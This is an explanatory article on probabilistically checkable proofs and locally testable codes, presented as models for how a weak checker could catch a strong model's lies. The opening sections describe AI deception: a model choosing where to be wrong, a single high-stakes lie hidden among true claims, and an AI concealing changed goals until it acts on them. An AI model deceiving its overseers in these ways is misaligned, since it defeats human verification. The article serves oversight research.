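# Probabilistically checkable proofs and locally testable codes as models of how lies could be made to spread and be caught

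## Why random checks miss a single lie

A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is written in a format that lets a reader check it by reading a few randomly chosen symbols. A true statement has a proof that passes every possible check, while any supposed proof of a false statement fails a fixed share of them. Locally testable codes apply a similar idea to stored data. A string far from every valid encoding fails many checks, each of which reads only a few symbols. Both ideas developed in the early 1990s, when computer scientists were asking how a weak but trustworthy machine could check a powerful but unreliable one.

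Researchers on AI oversight have taken up this theory because a person can check only a few of a strong model's claims. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and nobody can afford to have experts read every page. The model may also choose where to be wrong, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts that as the worst case for safety.

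Suppose a document contains 1,000,000 claims, exactly one of them false, and a checker has time to look up 100. If she picks them at random, she finds the false one with probability 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%. If she did this every day with a new document, she would expect to catch one lie in about 27 years.

Now suppose the same single lie made a tenth of all possible checks fail. Each random check would pass with probability 0.9, and all 100 would pass with probability 0.9^100, which is about 0.003%. She would find the lie with probability 1 − 0.9^100, about 99.997%, with the same number of checks.

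The general formula needs two quantities. The failing share, written γ, is the fraction of all possible checks that fail, and k is the number of checks the checker makes, each drawn at random and independently of the others. One check misses with probability 1 − γ and all k miss with probability (1 − γ)^k, so the chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − (1 − γ)^k.

| Failing share γ | 10 checks | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | Checks needed for a 99% chance |
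|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | about 4.6 million |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 4,603 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% | 459 |
| 10% | 65.1% | 99.997% | over 99.999% | 44 |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.999% | over 99.999% | 7 |

The formula doesn't include the document's length, so if a tenth of the possible checks would fail, 44 random checks give a 99% chance of detection whether the document has a thousand claims or a billion. When γ is small, the chance of detection is roughly k times γ, so doubling the chance takes twice as many checks. The number of checks in the top row is larger than the number of claims because independent draws sometimes land on the same claim twice. A checker who never repeats a claim still needs 990,000 checks, which covers nearly all of the claims.

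The formula also assumes that the checker recognises the lie whenever she checks it. If she spots only half of the false claims she looks at, γ falls by half. This matters little when the failing share is 10%, since 100 checks still have a 99.4% chance of catching a lie, but with one lie in a million the chance drops from 0.01% to 0.005%.

A liar has the best chance of escaping random checks by telling only the lie that matters most and keeping everything else true, so that as few checks as possible fail. Hiding the lie in a clever place doesn't help, because random draws reach every place equally often.

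### A map, a prover and a verifier

Quanta Magazine's *How Computer Scientists Learned to Reinvent the Proof* recounts how cryptographers in the 1980s split proving into two roles. The prover, usually the model in the AI case, supplies a claim and evidence for it, and may lie. The verifier, who is weaker but trusted, examines the evidence and accepts or rejects the claim.

Suppose a prover claims that a map can be painted with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, and offers a painted map as evidence. The verifier can check the borders one at a time by comparing the colours on either side. Each comparison is a local check, a test that reads only a few symbols of a long string (here, two colours) and passes or fails.

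Two properties make such an arrangement useful. Completeness means that the verifier accepts an honest prover with a true claim. If three colours are enough, the prover hands over a valid colouring and every border passes. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim with at least a stated probability, whatever the prover does. Arora and Safra (1998), in *Probabilistic Checking of Proofs*, set that probability at more than one half and require it for every string that a prover could offer as a proof. The method must therefore have that chance of catching even a prover who has studied it and picked the evidence that reveals least, so it is not enough to catch most liars or only careless ones.

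Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg all border one another, so with only three colours two of them must match, and at least one border fails. A verifier who inspects every border will find the failure, so full inspection has perfect soundness. Now suppose a map has 1,000,000 borders, and one group of four countries like this is the only obstacle to colouring it. The prover can colour everything else correctly and let a single border inside the group fail. A verifier who checks one random border then rejects the false claim with probability one in a million. Checking 100 random borders raises that to about one in 10,000, the case in the top row of the table.

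Map colouring belongs to a large class of problems that computer scientists call NP. A claim is in NP if, when it is true, it has a reasonably short proof that a verifier can check in reasonable time. (Formally, both the length and the time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim.) The definition puts no limit on how hard the proof is to find. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding a three-colouring, though anyone can check one. Quanta Magazine gives the everyday example of a restaurant bill for a million diners, which is tedious but straightforward to add up again line by line. As far as anyone knows, the opposite claim, that a map has no three-colouring, need not have a short proof.

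Random checks have the same weakness for logical formulas as for map borders, as Madhu Sudan explains in his review article *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*. A formula has up to n small conditions, each on three yes-or-no variables, and the prover claims that some setting of the variables meets them all. A verifier who tests one random condition reads just three bits. If the claim is false, every setting breaks at least one condition, but many false claims have settings that break only one, so the verifier may catch the prover with a probability of only about 1/n. Testing k conditions raises that probability roughly k-fold, the same slow gain as in the upper rows of the table.

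Given any mathematical assertion and a limit on length, one can construct a formula of this kind whose conditions can all be satisfied together exactly when the assertion has a proof within the limit. So an error can be as hard to find in an ordinary proof, in any formal system, as it was in the map. Sudan cites the old schoolroom proofs that 1 = 2, in which a single subtle slip sits among valid steps. Once a verifier finds an error in the formula format, it can expose the error by pointing at just three bits, but it may have to read the whole proof to find it.

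### Lies that need further lies

A familiar reason to hope for better odds is that lies tend to require other lies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and the risks of AI, illustrated this in his 2008 essay *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*. Someone who has to account for an absence invents a business trip. Asked what the trip was about, he invents confidential talks with a major client. When his questioner wants to ring the boss to thank him, he has to say the boss is out of the office. Yudkowsky argues that facts are entangled with other facts through cause and effect, and that a liar seldom knows all the facts he would have to change. He imagines falsely telling a geologist that a pebble came from a certain beach, without knowing what about the pebble might expose the lie.

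In terms of the formula, this is a claim that the failing share of a lie is usually larger than the liar thinks, provided the checker asks about related matters and knows how they are connected. It is a reasonable observation about human liars but a weak guarantee, and Yudkowsky concedes that not all lies come to light. In a follow-up essay, *Dark Side Epistemology*, he retold the story with a driveway pebble that someone passes off as a beach pebble. He then had to report that a geologist among his readers had corrected him, because most driveway pebbles come from beaches and an expert could not tell the difference.

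A reader's comment under the original essay gives an example more relevant to AI, in which an AI lies about what its goals have become. The commenter saw no way to expose that lie through its connections with other facts until the AI began to act on the goal. Some lies have many checkable consequences and others have almost none, and the liar chooses which to tell. Soundness has to hold even for the lie that is hardest to catch, and the structure of the world doesn't guarantee that this lie will fail any minimum number of checks.

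### Proofs in which an error spreads

Computer scientists found a way to build such a limit into the format of the evidence. In the 1980s several groups studied interactive proofs, in which the verifier puts random questions to the prover instead of reading a finished text. Ben-Or and colleagues then added a second prover. The verifier keeps the two apart, like a detective interviewing suspects in separate rooms, and asks them about related facts to look for contradictions. Fortnow and colleagues replaced the pair with a single prover who must fix in advance an answer to every question the verifier could ask. *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* describes the next step, which was to write out this table of answers in full. The resulting string is very long, but it is a proof in its own right, and a verifier can check it by looking up a few entries.

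Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991), in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, shortened such strings to nearly the length of an ordinary proof. They wanted to check very long arguments, such as the classification of the finite simple groups, a proof of perhaps 15,000 pages divided among a large team, so that probably no one person had checked all of it. They also had in mind the output of huge computations, where running the program again doesn't help if the fault lies in the program or the machine. They showed that a computer can turn any formal proof, in a reasonable amount of time, into a form they called a transparent proof. If even one bit of the underlying proof is wrong, more than 10% of the symbols in the encoded version would have to change to make it correct, so a verifier can detect the mistake by looking almost anywhere in that version.

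Simple repetition could not have done this. If the prover copies every line of a million-line proof a thousand times, one false line becomes a thousand false lines among a billion, and γ is unchanged. Copying only the false line would raise γ, but a dishonest prover has no reason to do that. A dishonest prover may also hand over a string that is not a valid encoding of anything, and soundness has to cover that case too.

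Leonid Levin, who co-wrote the 1991 paper, later gave the odds in his Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Holographic proof*, which is another name for the same kind of proof. One round of checking misses an error that matters with probability at most 50%, so k independent rounds all miss it with probability at most 1/2^k. This is as good as the bottom row of the table or better, and in that row seven rounds give a 99% chance of detection. Each round here reads more than one symbol. The work grows as a power of the logarithm of the proof's length, which is still very little for a long proof, and the PCP theorem of 1992 cut the reading to a constant number of symbols.

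Levin's qualification about errors "that matter" limits what the verifier catches. A few flipped bits in an otherwise correct transparent proof are like misprints that a proofreader can correct from context, and the verifier may let them pass. It detects strings that no such correction could turn into a proof of the claim.

The claim has to meet conditions too. It must be formal and self-contained, and a theorem that takes one line in English can fill a book once it includes the definitions and axioms behind it. Levin's example is the theorem that a closed curve divides the plane into two parts. Defining a curve alone takes a good deal of advanced calculus. The verifier must also receive the claim in an error-correcting code, a redundant form that allows the original to be recovered after some damage. If the claim were in plain text, a verifier who read only a few symbols would probably miss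 a change to a single symbol. A prover could then announce a remarkable theorem and attach a correct proof of a worthless statement that differs from it in one bit.

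## How an error-correcting code spreads a small change

An error-correcting code defeats the trick of announcing one statement and attaching a correct proof of another that differs by one bit, because the encoded versions of the two statements differ in a large share of positions. A code is a rule that turns each possible message into a longer string, called a codeword. Most strings of that length are not codewords. The relative distance between two strings, written δ, is the fraction of positions in which they differ, so 0110 and 0111 are at relative distance 1/4. For a single string, δ is its relative distance from the nearest codeword.

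In a useful code, any two codewords differ in a large share of their positions. Copying the message many times can't achieve this, just as copying a proof couldn't raise the share of its checks that fail. The code has to mix the message bits together so that each one affects a large share of the positions.

### The Hadamard code on three bits

The Hadamard code writes down every sum that the message bits can form. Addition here follows the rule 1 + 1 = 0, so a sum is 1 when an odd number of its terms are 1. Three message bits a₁, a₂ and a₃ give eight sums, because each bit can be in or out. Each position has a three-digit label x, whose ones mark the bits that go into the sum, and position x holds

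f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃.

The table gives the codeword of the message 101, followed by the codewords after a change to its first, second or third bit.

| Position x | Sum | 101 | 001 (first bit changed) | 111 (second bit changed) | 100 (third bit changed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 (no bits) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | a₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | a₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | a₂ + a₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
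| 100 | a₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | a₁ + a₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | a₁ + a₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | a₁ + a₂ + a₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the three changed codewords differs from the first in exactly four of its eight positions. For messages of any length, the codewords of two different messages differ in exactly half their positions. Two different messages must differ in at least one bit, say the second. The positions then form pairs whose labels differ only in the second digit, such as 100 and 110. Moving from one position in a pair to the other adds the second message bit to the sum, which changes the value in the codeword of the message where that bit is 1 but not in the other codeword. So the two codewords agree at one position in each pair and differ at the other.

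The Hadamard code's drawback is its length. It encodes an n-bit message as 2^n bits, which is about a million bits for a 20-bit message and about 1.3 × 10^30 for a 100-bit message. A verifier reads only a few positions, but the prover has to supply all of them, so constructions of short proofs apply the Hadamard code only to small pieces.

### A test that reads three bits

A dishonest prover can take the codeword of 101 and alter a few positions to suit the questions he expects. Around 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised what is now called the BLR test, which can be used to check the Hadamard code for such changes. They wanted to check computer programs. Their plan, as summarised in Warmbrand's *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003), was to test whether a program is mostly right, then use the imperfect program to compute correct answers.

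1. Pick two labels x and y at random, independently of each other.
2. Add them digit by digit, with 1 + 1 = 0, to get a third label x + y.
3. Read f(x), f(y) and f(x + y), and accept if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y).

A codeword always passes the BLR test. For example, if x = 110 and y = 011, then x + y = 101, and (a₁ + a₂) + (a₂ + a₃) = a₁ + a₃ because a₂ appears twice and cancels. Mathematicians call a function with this property linear, so the BLR test is also known as the linearity test.

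If position 110 in the codeword of 101 is flipped from 1 to 0, the test fails for 18 of the 64 ordered pairs (x, y). For example, with x = 100 and y = 010, the verifier reads 1 and 0, which add up to 1, but finds 0 at position 110. The flipped position appears as x in eight pairs, as y in eight and as x + y in eight, which makes 24 readings. In three pairs, (110, 110), (110, 000) and (000, 110), the verifier reads it twice and the two errors cancel, so the test passes. Subtracting those six readings leaves 18, each from a different failing pair.

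The damage covers one position in eight, or 12.5% of the string, but 28% of the tests fail. Flipping any other position has the same effect, except for position 000, where 22 pairs fail. (When x and y are both 000, all three readings hit the flipped position, and three errors don't cancel.)

### Why the failing share is at least the distance

In 1996, Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues proved in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two* that a string at distance δ from the Hadamard code fails the linearity test with probability at least δ. They used Fourier analysis, which breaks a function into a weighted sum of simple patterns, in this case the codewords themselves.

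The proof begins by replacing bits with signs. Let F(x) be +1 where f(x) = 0 and −1 where f(x) = 1. Adding bits now corresponds to multiplying signs, so the product F(x)F(y)F(x + y) is +1 when the test accepts and −1 when it rejects. Its average over all pairs is

(1 − γ) − γ = 1 − 2γ.

The next step is to score the string against every codeword. Let χₐ be the codeword of message a, also written in signs, and let the score cₐ be the average of F(x)χₐ(x) over all positions. An agreement contributes +1 and a disagreement −1, so a codeword at distance δₐ from the string has the score cₐ = 1 − 2δₐ. The nearest codeword has the highest score, 1 − 2δ.

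These scores are the weights in the Fourier sum because of the code's half-and-half property. Any two different codewords agree in half of the positions and disagree in the other half, so their product averages 0, which means they are at right angles. There are 2^n codewords and 2^n positions, so the codewords form a complete set of axes, and F is the sum of all cₐχₐ. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the scores add up to the average of F², which is 1.

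The last step puts this sum into the product F(x)F(y)F(x + y). Multiplying out gives one term for every choice of three codewords. Since χₐ(x + y) = χₐ(x)χₐ(y), the right angles make every term average to 0 unless all three codewords are the same. Only the cubes remain:

1 − 2γ = sum of all cₐ³.

Each cube is a score times its square. Replacing the unsquared score in each product with the highest score cannot lower the total, and the squares add up to 1, so the sum of the cubes is at most 1 − 2δ. Hence 1 − 2γ ≤ 1 − 2δ, so γ ≥ δ.

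In the eight-bit example, the original codeword is at distance 1/8 from the damaged string and scores 3/4. Four of the other seven codewords differ from the original at the flipped position, so the flip brings the string closer to them, to distance 3/8 and a score of 1/4. It moves the string away from the remaining three, to distance 5/8 and a score of −1/4. The squares of the scores add up to 9/16 + 7/16 = 1. The cubes add up to 27/64 + 4/64 − 3/64 = 28/64, so γ is 18/64, which matches the count of pairs.

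The string fails more often than the theorem requires, and Bellare and colleagues also give an exact formula that accounts for the difference:

γ = 3δ − 6δ² + 4s,

where s is the probability that all three readings hit damaged positions. With light damage the test fails about 3δ of the time, because each test has three chances to hit a bad position. If 10% of a string is wrong, γ is at least 24%, and 17 tests, which read 51 bits, give a 99% chance of at least one failure, however long the string is.

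Heavier damage doesn't always cause more failures. The part of the formula without s peaks at 37.5% when δ is 1/4, then falls to zero at δ = 1/2, where the Fourier bound still guarantees a failure rate of at least 50%. Across all δ of 1/4 or more, the lowest possible failure rate is 45/128, about 35%.

This depends on the arithmetic of bits. Coppersmith found a function on whole numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, at a large multiple of three. It rounds each number to the nearest multiple of three. Rounding two numbers and then adding them usually gives the same answer as adding them and then rounding, so the function fails only 2/9 of the tests, although it differs from every linear function in two thirds of its values.

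Passing the test establishes only that the string is close to some codeword. The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) point out that it doesn't reveal which of the 2^n codewords that is, and the codeword of a false message passes as reliably as that of a true one. The test also tends to miss very small numbers of errors. For a 20-bit message, the codeword has about a million positions, and flipping one of them makes only about three tests in a million fail.

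### Reading around the damage

The prover may have damaged exactly the position that the verifier cares about. She can recover its original value without relying on that position, by a method called self-correction. To read position x, she picks a random label r and computes

f(x + r) + f(r).

In an intact codeword, the readings at r and x + r add up to f(x), because r counts twice and cancels. If a fraction δ of the positions is damaged, each reading hits a damaged position with probability δ, because r and x + r are each equally likely to be any label. The sum is therefore wrong with probability at most 2δ.

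In the example, reading position 110 directly always gives the wrong value, 0. Self-correction gives the right value, 1, for six of the eight choices of r, all except 000 and 110. Taking the majority over 11 random draws lowers the chance of an error from 25% to about 3%.

The prover gains nothing by choosing which positions to corrupt, because the verifier reads random positions whatever x is. As long as δ is below 1/4, the majority recovers the value of the unique nearest codeword at every position. The prover's string is either close to a codeword, which commits him to one message that the verifier can read position by position, or far from every codeword, in which case a fixed share of the tests fail.

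Wu, in *Probabilistically checkable proofs (II)*, a set of lecture notes for a course at Penn State, uses self-correction for a second proof that the test works, without Fourier analysis. Let g be the table that the majority would produce, so that g(x) is the more frequent value of f(x + r) + f(r) as r varies. If a share γ of all tests fail, then for every x at least 1 − 2γ of the choices of r agree with the majority. Now take any two labels x and z, and use the same random r for three corrections:

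- the sum of f(x + r) and f(r) should give g(x);
- the sum of f(z + r) and f(r) should give g(z);
- the sum of f(x + r) and f(z + r) should give g(x + z), because the labels x + r and z + r differ by x + z.

Each of these three equations fails with probability at most 2γ. If γ is below 1/6, the three failure probabilities add up to less than 1, so all three equations hold for at least one r. Adding them cancels every f and leaves g(x) + g(z) = g(x + z). This equation doesn't contain r, so it holds for every x and z, and g is a codeword. The original string differs from g in at most a 2γ fraction of positions, which is a somewhat weaker guarantee than the Fourier proof gives.

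### Polynomials make shorter codewords

Polynomials also spread small changes, and do so much more efficiently. The symbols are now whole numbers from 0 to 100, with arithmetic that wraps around at 101, so that 100 + 2 = 1. Because 101 is prime, we can divide by any number except 0. Mathematicians call such a system a field.

A message of three numbers, 0, 1 and 4, determines exactly one polynomial of degree at most 2 with those values at t = 0, 1 and 2, namely t². The codeword lists the polynomial's values, modulo 101, at all 101 points. If the last number of the message changes from 4 to 6, the polynomial becomes 2t² − t, whose value is 15 instead of 9 at t = 3, and 89 instead of 100 at t = 10. The two polynomials differ by t² − t = t(t − 1), which is zero only at t = 0 and t = 1, so changing one number of the message changes 99 of the codeword's 101 symbols.

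A nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable is zero at no more than d points. Two different polynomials of degree at most d therefore agree on at most d points, because their difference is zero wherever they agree. With degree at most 2 over a field of 101 elements, any two different codewords differ in at least 98% of positions. A message of three field elements carries about 20 bits of information. The Hadamard code needs about a million bits to encode that much, while the polynomial codeword has 101 symbols of seven bits each, or 707 bits.

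Longer messages usually call for polynomials in several variables, and the limit on agreement carries over. According to the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a nonzero polynomial of total degree d over a field of q elements is zero at a random point with probability at most d/q. (The total degree is the largest sum of exponents in any term, so xy² has total degree 3.)

In *ZK Proofs*, Katz sketches a proof that removes one variable at a time. If i is the highest power of the last variable that appears in the polynomial, the coefficient of that power is a polynomial in the other variables, of degree at most d − i. At random values of those variables, the coefficient is zero with probability at most (d − i)/q, by the same lemma with one variable fewer. If it isn't zero, the polynomial that remains has degree i in the last variable alone, and is zero with probability at most i/q. The two bounds add up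 to d/q.

To apply this to ordinary data, one first turns a table of bits into a polynomial. A low-degree extension of the table is a polynomial of low degree over a larger field that matches the table at every point where the table has an entry. Take the four-entry table with 0 at (0,0), 1 at (0,1), 1 at (1,0) and 0 at (1,1). The polynomial u + v − 2uv has these four values, and it also has a value at every other pair of numbers from 0 to 100, for a total of 10,201 points. If the last entry changes from 0 to 1, the extension becomes u + v − uv. The two extensions differ by uv, which is zero only at the 201 points where u or v is zero, so changing one of the four entries changes the extension at the other 10,000 points.

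The same method works for a table of a million bits, as many as the document in the earlier example had claims. Suppose the bits are arranged in a cube of 100 by 100 by 100 and the field has 1,009 elements. An extension in three variables then needs degree at most 99 in each, or 297 in total. It has about a billion values, while the Hadamard codeword of the same table would have 2^1,000,000 positions. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, changing a single bit of the table alters at least 70% of the extension's values. Two people could therefore check whether their tables match by comparing the extensions at four random positions, with less than a 1% chance of missing a difference.

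### Testing along lines

A prover can also fill a table with values that don't come from any low-degree polynomial, so the verifier needs a counterpart to the BLR test. A polynomial of degree d in many variables becomes a one-variable polynomial of degree at most d when restricted to any straight line. Rubinfeld and Sudan's low-degree test picks a random line, reads the table at every point on it and checks that the values fit such a polynomial.

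In the line-versus-point version, the prover supplies a second table that lists a one-variable polynomial for every line. The verifier picks a random point and a random line through it, and checks that the line's polynomial agrees with the first table at that point. For degree 2 in the plane over the field of 101 elements, the second table lists three coefficients for each of 10,302 lines, and each check reads four numbers.

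Friedl and Sudan proved the standard guarantee in 1995, as stated in *An Improved Line-Point Low-Degree Test* (Harsha, Kumar and colleagues, 2023). If the share γ of failing checks is below 1%, the table of points is within distance 4γ of a polynomial of degree d, provided the field is larger than some constant times d. Self-correction still works, because the verifier can recover the value at a damaged point by picking a random line through it, reading d + 1 other points on that line and computing the missing value from the polynomial through them.

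The 2023 paper's own theorem concerns tables that fail most of the checks. Even if only a small share ε of the checks pass, the table still agrees with some degree-d polynomial on nearly that share of the points. Arora and Sudan had proved a result of this kind only for fields larger than about d⁴, which for degree 100 means over 100 million elements. Raz and Safra had proved one for smaller fields by testing on planes, but this requires reading q² values for a whole plane instead of q for a line.

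Proof builders want to use fewer lines because the number of lines largely determines the proof's length, but with fewer lines a false table can pass more easily. Suppose the verifier tests only rows and columns for degree 2. The polynomial x²y² passes every check because it is quadratic along each row and column, but it becomes x⁴ along the diagonal y = x.

Harsha, Kopparty and colleagues (2026), in *On derandomizing the line-point low-degree test*, found a more serious failure in the plane. They restricted the lines to about √q directions and built a table that agrees, on an average line, with a polynomial of degree √q/2 at about half of the points. Yet the table agrees with any single polynomial of comparable degree on only a vanishing share of all points. They also proved that no such table exists once the field is large enough compared with the square of the degree. The test then works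 with a number of directions that depends only on ε, although the polynomial it finds may have twice the intended degree. Their counterexample works only in fields where adding 1 to itself a few times gives 0, and nobody has yet settled whether other fields allow one.

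## When local checks reveal a distant error

The linearity test and the line tests offer the same kind of guarantee, that a string far from every valid encoding fails a large share of the checks. Codes with this guarantee are locally testable. Dinur, Evra and colleagues (2021), in *Locally Testable Codes with constant rate, distance, and locality*, describe such a code by four numbers:

- the rate, which is the length of the message divided by the length of the codeword;
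- the distance, which is the smallest relative distance between two different codewords;
- the locality q, which is the number of symbols that one check reads;
- the detection constant κ, which ties a string's failing share to its distance from the nearest codeword.

Every codeword must pass every check, and every string must satisfy

γ ≥ κδ.

If the tester draws some checks more often than others, γ is the probability that the drawn check fails. The same κ has to work for every code in a family of ever longer codes. If κ is 1/10 and 20% of a string is wrong, at least 2% of the checks fail, so 228 random checks give at least a 99% chance of detection, however long the string is.

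The Hadamard code was the first example. It has distance 1/2, locality 3 and κ = 1, but its rate falls towards zero as messages get longer. Daniel Spielman explained in his PhD thesis in the 1990s why engineers would want a better rate. A receiver could read a few bits of a damaged signal, estimate whether the decoder could repair it, and if not, ask for a new copy at once. He added that every then known code with such a checker had a rate approaching zero.

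### Codes with large distance and no useful test

A code can have large distance without being locally testable, because distance measures only how much codewords differ from one another, and a local test must also reject strings that are far from every codeword. In the code formed by evaluating polynomials of degree at most 50 at every point of the field of 101 elements, any two codewords differ in more than half of their positions. But any 51 values lie on some polynomial of degree at most 50, so a check that reads at most 51 symbols and accepts all codewords must accept every string. Ben-Sasson, Harsha and Raskhodnikova (2005), in *Some 3CNF Properties Are Hard to Test*, credit the general form of this example to Madhu Sudan.

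Robert Gallager introduced low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes in the 1960s. Each check in these codes requires a few bits to add up to 0, and each bit takes part in only a few checks. Any string that isn't a codeword breaks at least one check, so a few bits are always enough to expose it. A locally testable code needs small checks like these, but Dinur, Evra and colleagues (2022) point out in *Good Locally Testable Codes* that having them doesn't make a code locally testable.

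Gallager chose the checks at random and showed that the resulting code very probably has a large distance. The distance is large because of a property called expansion, which means that any small set of bits takes part in nearly as many different checks as possible. If two codewords differed in only a few positions, those positions would be spread over so many checks that some check would contain exactly one of them. That check's sum would then differ between the two codewords, but it has to be 0 in both. So any two codewords differ in many positions.

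A lightly damaged codeword fails many of its checks. The strings that escape detection are much farther from the code.

### Breaking one check and no others

Cohen, Leigh and colleagues (2026), in *Good Quantum Locally Testable Codes from Lossless Cubical Complexes*, explain the difficulty with a thought experiment. If an LDPC code's checks are independent, meaning that none is a sum of others, deleting one check doubles the number of codewords. The code's distance hardly changes, because the deletion barely affects the expansion. Each new codeword therefore differs from each old one in a large share of positions. Restoring the check turns the new codewords into invalid strings that are far from every valid one but break only that check.

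Suppose such a code has 1,000,000 bits, with each bit in seven checks and 14 bits in each check. It then has 500,000 checks, and a random one exposes the bad string with probability 1 in 500,000. For a 99% chance of detection, the verifier needs about 2.3 million random checks, which require 32 million bit reads, 32 times as many as reading the whole string once.

Ben-Sasson, Harsha and Raskhodnikova proved that adding checks together doesn't let a verifier test random LDPC codes by reading only a few bits. If a string breaks exactly one check in a sum, it also breaks the sum, and bits that appear twice cancel, so in some codes the sum of many checks might involve only a few bits. In a random LDPC code, with high probability, the sum of any sizeable share of the checks involves a number of bits proportional to the code's length. A verifier who reads fewer bits can cover only a small share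 of the checks and will probably miss the broken one. They also proved that, for linear codes, it doesn't help the verifier to choose later positions based on earlier answers or to sometimes reject valid codewords. Any test for a random LDPC code must therefore read a number of bits proportional to the code's length.

They then rewrote the codes so that each check involves only three bits, and the result still held. By contrast, when each check involves only two bits, about √n reads are always enough to test a string of n bits.

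The theorem describes how the number of bits a tester must read grows with the length of the string, but it has little bearing on codes of practical size. Under the conditions in its proof, the share of the string that a tester must read is below 1.5 × 10^−26, which is less than one bit of any string that a computer could store. Ben-Sasson and colleagues did not try to improve the constants.

### Why the checks must overlap

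The Hadamard code can be made to fail in the same way if the verifier uses too few of its checks. When a position's label has two or more ones, splitting off the last 1 gives two labels with fewer ones, and the position should hold the sum of the values at those two labels. Position 1110…0, for example, should hold the sum of positions 1100…0 and 0010…0. For a 20-bit message this gives 1,048,555 checks, and one more requires the position labelled with all zeros to hold 0. These checks are independent, and together they define the code.

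Suppose a string holds 1 exactly where the first two digits of the label are both 1. It differs from the nearest codeword in a quarter of its positions, but it fails only the check for position 1100…0, which holds 1 although both simpler positions hold 0. The check for 1110…0 passes because the string has the same error at 1100…0, and the checks for all longer labels pass in the same way. A random check from this set fails with probability less than one in a million. The full linearity test, which uses every pair of labels, rejects the same string 37.5% of the time.

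The extra checks help because they restrict which checks can fail together. The three-bit Hadamard code has seven positions besides 000, which always holds 0. These seven positions have seven checks, one for each set of three positions whose labels add up to 000, though four of the checks would be enough to define the code. Each position belongs to three checks, and any two positions share exactly one. For any position, the four checks that don't involve it add up to 0 whatever the string contains, because every other position appears in exactly two of them and cancels. The number of those four checks that fail is therefore always even.

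This rules out a single failed check. If only one check failed, we could pick a position outside it, and exactly one of the corresponding four checks would fail, which is a contradiction. If exactly two failed, picking a position in one but not the other would give the same contradiction. Every invalid string therefore fails at least three of the seven checks. Cohen and colleagues call such relations "checks on checks".

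In *Locally Testable Codes Require Redundant Testers* (2009), Ben-Sasson, Guruswami and colleagues proved that every locally testable code with long messages needs some checks that depend on others. Suppose the checks are independent, each reads at most q symbols, and the message has k symbols. Then some string differs from every codeword by more than a third of the code's distance, yet fails a randomly drawn check with probability at most q/k, even if the tester draws some checks more often than others. For three-symbol checks and a 1,000-symbol message, that is at most 0.3%.

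The proof is easiest to follow when the symbols are bits, every check is equally likely to be chosen, and the checks read each position equally often. Suppose a code of length n had a good test made of m = n − k independent checks.

1. Because the checks are independent, each has a string that breaks it and no other. The test rejects that string with probability only 1/m, so if the test is good, the string must be within a few positions of a codeword. Subtracting the codeword leaves a string with only a few ones that still breaks only that check. Call it a single-fault string.
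2. Every string is the sum of a codeword and the single-fault strings for the checks that it breaks, because subtracting those single-fault strings leaves something that breaks no check.
3. Consider the n strings that contain a single 1. They are independent, and there are only n − k single-fault strings, so for at least one of them the sum in step 2 includes a nonzero codeword.
4. That codeword has ones in a fixed share of all positions. The single-fault strings have to cancel nearly all of these ones, and each contains only a few, so the number of single-fault strings in the sum is proportional to n. A string with a single 1 would therefore break a fixed share of all checks.
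5. But it can break only the checks that read the position of its 1, and these make up a share q/n of the total. For a long code this is a contradiction.

A moderate number of redundant checks is needed. Ben-Sasson and colleagues show that if the message is long and strings far from the code must fail 10% of equally likely checks, the checks must outnumber an independent set by at least about 11%. For binary codes, three times as many checks as an independent set are always enough if each check may read more symbols. But according to *Dense locally testable codes cannot have constant rate and distance* (2010), a code with too dense a set of tests has to give up either its rate or its distance. In the Hadamard code, the number of three-bit checks grows as the square of the codeword's length.

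### Bits on squares

By the 2000s, coding theorists could keep the distance and locality constant while the rate fell only slowly with the length n, in proportion to a power of 1/log n. Others kept the rate and distance constant, but their checks had to read more symbols as the length grew. Experts were unsure whether a code could keep all three constant. In 2021 two groups independently constructed codes that do.

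Dinur and colleagues began with a group, a set with a multiplication in which every element has an inverse. The moves of a Rubik's cube form a group, and as in most groups, the order of multiplication matters. They chose two subsets of the group, A and B, each containing the inverses of its members. They then drew a point for every element g of the group and connected it to ag for every a in A and to gb for every b in B.

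Multiplying g by a on the left and by b on the right gives the same result in either order, since (ag)b = a(gb). The points g, ag, agb and gb therefore form the corners of a square, and each square carries one bit of the codeword.

If A and B have ten elements each, every point is a corner of 100 squares. The bits on those squares form a 10-by-10 table, with a row for each a in A and a column for each b in B. Each bit appears in four tables, one for each corner of its square, so a group of 1,000,000 elements gives 25 million bits. The tables at g and ag share a row, which holds the bits on the ten squares along the edge between those two points. The tables at g and gb share a column.

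A string is a codeword if every row and every column of every table belongs to a small code, here of length ten. Tables of this kind form what mathematicians call a tensor code, which has redundancy built in. Suppose the small code consists of all rows with an even number of ones. Adding up the row sums gives the same total as adding up the column sums, so a row can't fail alone. Another row or at least one column has to fail with it. (The actual construction needs a small code with a larger distance.)

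To test a string, the verifier picks a random point, reads the whole table at that point and checks that the table belongs to the tensor code. If the small code has rate R, the large code has rate at least 4R − 3, so a small code of rate 7/8 gives a large code of rate at least 1/2. The large code's distance depends on expansion, which Dinur and colleagues measure by a number λ that is smaller when the points are better connected. If the small code has relative distance d, the large code has relative distance at least d²(d − λ), whatever the size of the group.

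### How the tables force one another to agree

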